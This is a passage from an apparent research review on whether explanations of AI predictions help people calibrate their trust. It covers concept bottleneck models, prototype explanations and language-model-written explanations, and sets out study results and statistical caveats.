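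Clinicians' trust depended heavily on whether they agreed with the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. In the last phase, they could see how certain the model was, but their trust was nearly the same for its certain diagnoses (6.95) and its uncertain ones (6.96).

A later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that detailed explanations in medical terms raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a standard AI system. The earlier study may have missed a gain of that size. Higher accuracy alone does not show whether dermatologists caught more of the model's errors or just followed more of its good advice.

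### Letting people change the concepts

A concept bottleneck model calculates its answer from supplied concepts, so a user can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes, which researchers call an intervention. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested interventions in two studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 skin images with a model that was right on 70% of them. The doctors could adjust clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and half of the doctors also saw attribution maps. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand.

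Furby and colleagues measured trust as agreement with the model. Agreement is closer to reliance than to stated trust. It also overstates reliance, because a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone still counts as trusting the model.

The blackjack players were split between an accurate model and a less accurate one. Some saw only the suggested move, and others also saw the concepts.

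| Model | What players saw | Agreement with the model | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Move only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate | Move and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | Move only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate | Move and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Furby and colleagues conclude in their abstract that closer agreement did not significantly improve accuracy. That is true of interventions (p = 0.27), but players who only saw the concepts made significantly more correct moves than those who saw none (p = 0.042). The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one of several comparisons and from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

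Interventions appeared to raise agreement from 77.1% to 86.7%, but this is hard to interpret because a player counted as agreeing if their move matched any of the model's suggestions, including those it made after an intervention. Someone who disagreed with the model could change the concepts until it suggested the move they already wanted, and this would count as trust. Only 23 of the 52 players who could intervene did so, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

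The doctors intervened on about a quarter of the images. On those, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the others. Because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions helped doctors calibrate their trust. But the doctors chose where to intervene, presumably on images where they already doubted the model. An agreement rate near 70% also does not show that they agreed with the model when it was correct, as the last two rows of the 100-case example illustrate. Doctors who intervened were no more accurate than those who did not (78.6% and 78.0%).

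### Catching a model's mistakes

The clearest evidence on appropriate reliance comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). Its two studies included 705 people after exclusions. Each person classified 10 items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. One group had no help, another saw the model's label, a third also saw six supplied concepts, and a fourth could change those concepts.

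In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's label, and 83% in each of the two groups that also saw concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The three groups with help did not differ significantly. On the emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

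The model was right on 80% of the emails, so these results can be roughly applied to the 100-case example. With the label alone, people would follow about 70 of the 80 right answers and 9 of the 20 wrong ones. With concepts, they would follow about 69 right answers and 6 wrong ones. This is consistent with better reliance, since people rejected more wrong answers but only slightly more right ones. However, the result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and each person saw only two errors.

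People who could change the concepts mostly changed those the model had detected wrongly, so they seem to have checked the concepts against the email.

In the second study, 342 people used concepts such as a striped chest to tell two species of sparrow apart. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. People who use the controls may already be more careful, which would make the controls seem more helpful than they are. The sparrow study excluded 38% of recruits, mainly for inattention, so its results may not hold for less attentive users. Bogani and colleagues also found signs that badly detected concepts reduce trust in the model, which is appropriate if the model's answers are unreliable too.

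### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

No comparable trial seems to exist for discovered concepts. The nearest evidence concerns prototypes, small patches of training images that a classifier learns to treat as typical of a class. Nobody has to label the patches, but unlike *CRAFT*'s concepts, they are built into the classifier.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested two prototype-based models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with two kinds of heat map. They ran 19 small studies with 950 people in total. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, then judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people had to use the explanation.

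| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already heard. We can't tell from the study how much the explanations contributed, because it had no group that judged predictions without them. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for judging. The gap between the two columns is about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet but only 3 for ProtoTree, so ProtoPNet's explanations gave people some help in recognising errors and ProtoTree's gave them almost none.

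In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible species and chose which was correct. When the model was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. They may have struggled partly because people's judgments of which patches look alike differ from the models' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was only 0.06.

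*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the models' similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. It also argues that people are unreliable at putting fine-grained numbers on vague ideas such as similarity. These objections weaken *HIVE*'s verdict on prototypes more than its warning about belief, which also applies to the heat maps.

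Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were willing to give up some accuracy for explanations, even though the explanations often failed to reveal errors. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with explanations before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task.

### Feeling that one understands

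Asking people how well they understand a method can't replace testing them. In *HIVE*, people rated their understanding of a method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but at 3.5 once they learned their scores. In the black-border study, the least accurate group was the most confident.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts and heat maps, with and without a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The increase was about the same for local and global explanations. The study did not check whether participants actually understood the model or whether their trust was warranted. None of the explanations used discovered concepts.

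Truss and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the rise in trust came through the rise in understanding. The estimate was 0.24 of the 0.26 points. This does not establish that people trusted the model because they understood it better, since the researchers never tested what people had understood. A fluent text can create an illusion of understanding, as they acknowledge. The same person also rated both understanding and trust for each chart, so a good overall impression would have raised both ratings.

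The prompt may also have contributed, since it included an instruction for the language model to mention any available accuracy improvements. According to the text about a heat map for faulty circuit boards, such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Readers might reasonably trust a tool more after reading this, whether or not they understood the heat map. Participants did not have to accept or reject any predictions, so the study provides no evidence about reliance.

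Asking people about trust in more detail may not help much. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a heat map and a reliability score. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, but had difficulty telling the three apart. Their trust did not become better matched to the model's performance as they saw more cases. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) uses interviews to study how explanations could support people who work with AI, but what people say they want from an explanation does not show when they would overrule the model.

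### Do familiar names help people or mislead them?

Concepts should help people scrutinise a model because people can check them against the input. If a model calls an email fraudulent because of "time pressure" and the email mentions no deadline, the reader has a specific reason for doubt. Bogani and colleagues' email study supports this argument. In a concept bottleneck model, a mistake must come from wrongly detected concepts or from how the model combines them. A concept-based explanation of an ordinary network offers less protection, because the mistake may come from something the concepts leave out.

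A familiar name may make an explanation convincing before anyone has checked it. Lawyers trusted Lakkaraju and Bastani's biased bail classifier far more when its explanation cited acceptable reasons. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians reported more trust when the model's explanations used their professional language, but they did not become significantly more accurate. Even when they agreed with the model's diagnosis, their trust was only very weakly related to how closely its reasons matched their own (a correlation of 0.09). Familiar reasons may therefore matter less than the presence of an explanation. Neither study compared the same concepts with and without names, so neither can separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of having an explanation.

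Discovered concepts could make both effects worse. A dermatologist knows what "grey patterns" means and can look for them on the mole, but the user of a discovered concept has to guess what to look for. A wrong guess that happens to fit the photograph increases the user's trust for the wrong reason. A concept with no obvious name might make people more cautious, or they might ignore it.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

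The table lists the studies that measured each kind of trust. The last column matters most for appropriate reliance, because it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Explanation | Users | Stated trust | Confidence in own answer | Agreement with the model | Response to right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied concepts | Lay people | Bogani and colleagues | Bogani and colleagues | Furby and colleagues | Bogani and colleagues |
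| Supplied concepts | Clinicians | Chanda and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues; Furby and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
| Learned prototypes | Lay people | Kim and colleagues, as belief in single predictions | None known | None known | Kim and colleagues, for belief but not decisions |
| Discovered concepts | Lay people | None known | Achtibat and colleagues, for judgements about a fault | None known | None known |
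| Discovered concepts | Experts making decisions in their own field | None known | None known | None known | None known |

All the evidence on experts comes from studies of skin disease, so even supplied concepts have not been tested with other professionals, such as loan officers or engineers. These trials also explained one case at a time. None compared local explanations with a global summary of the same concepts, or gave people both, so they do not show whether knowing how a model usually behaves helps someone decide when to overrule it.
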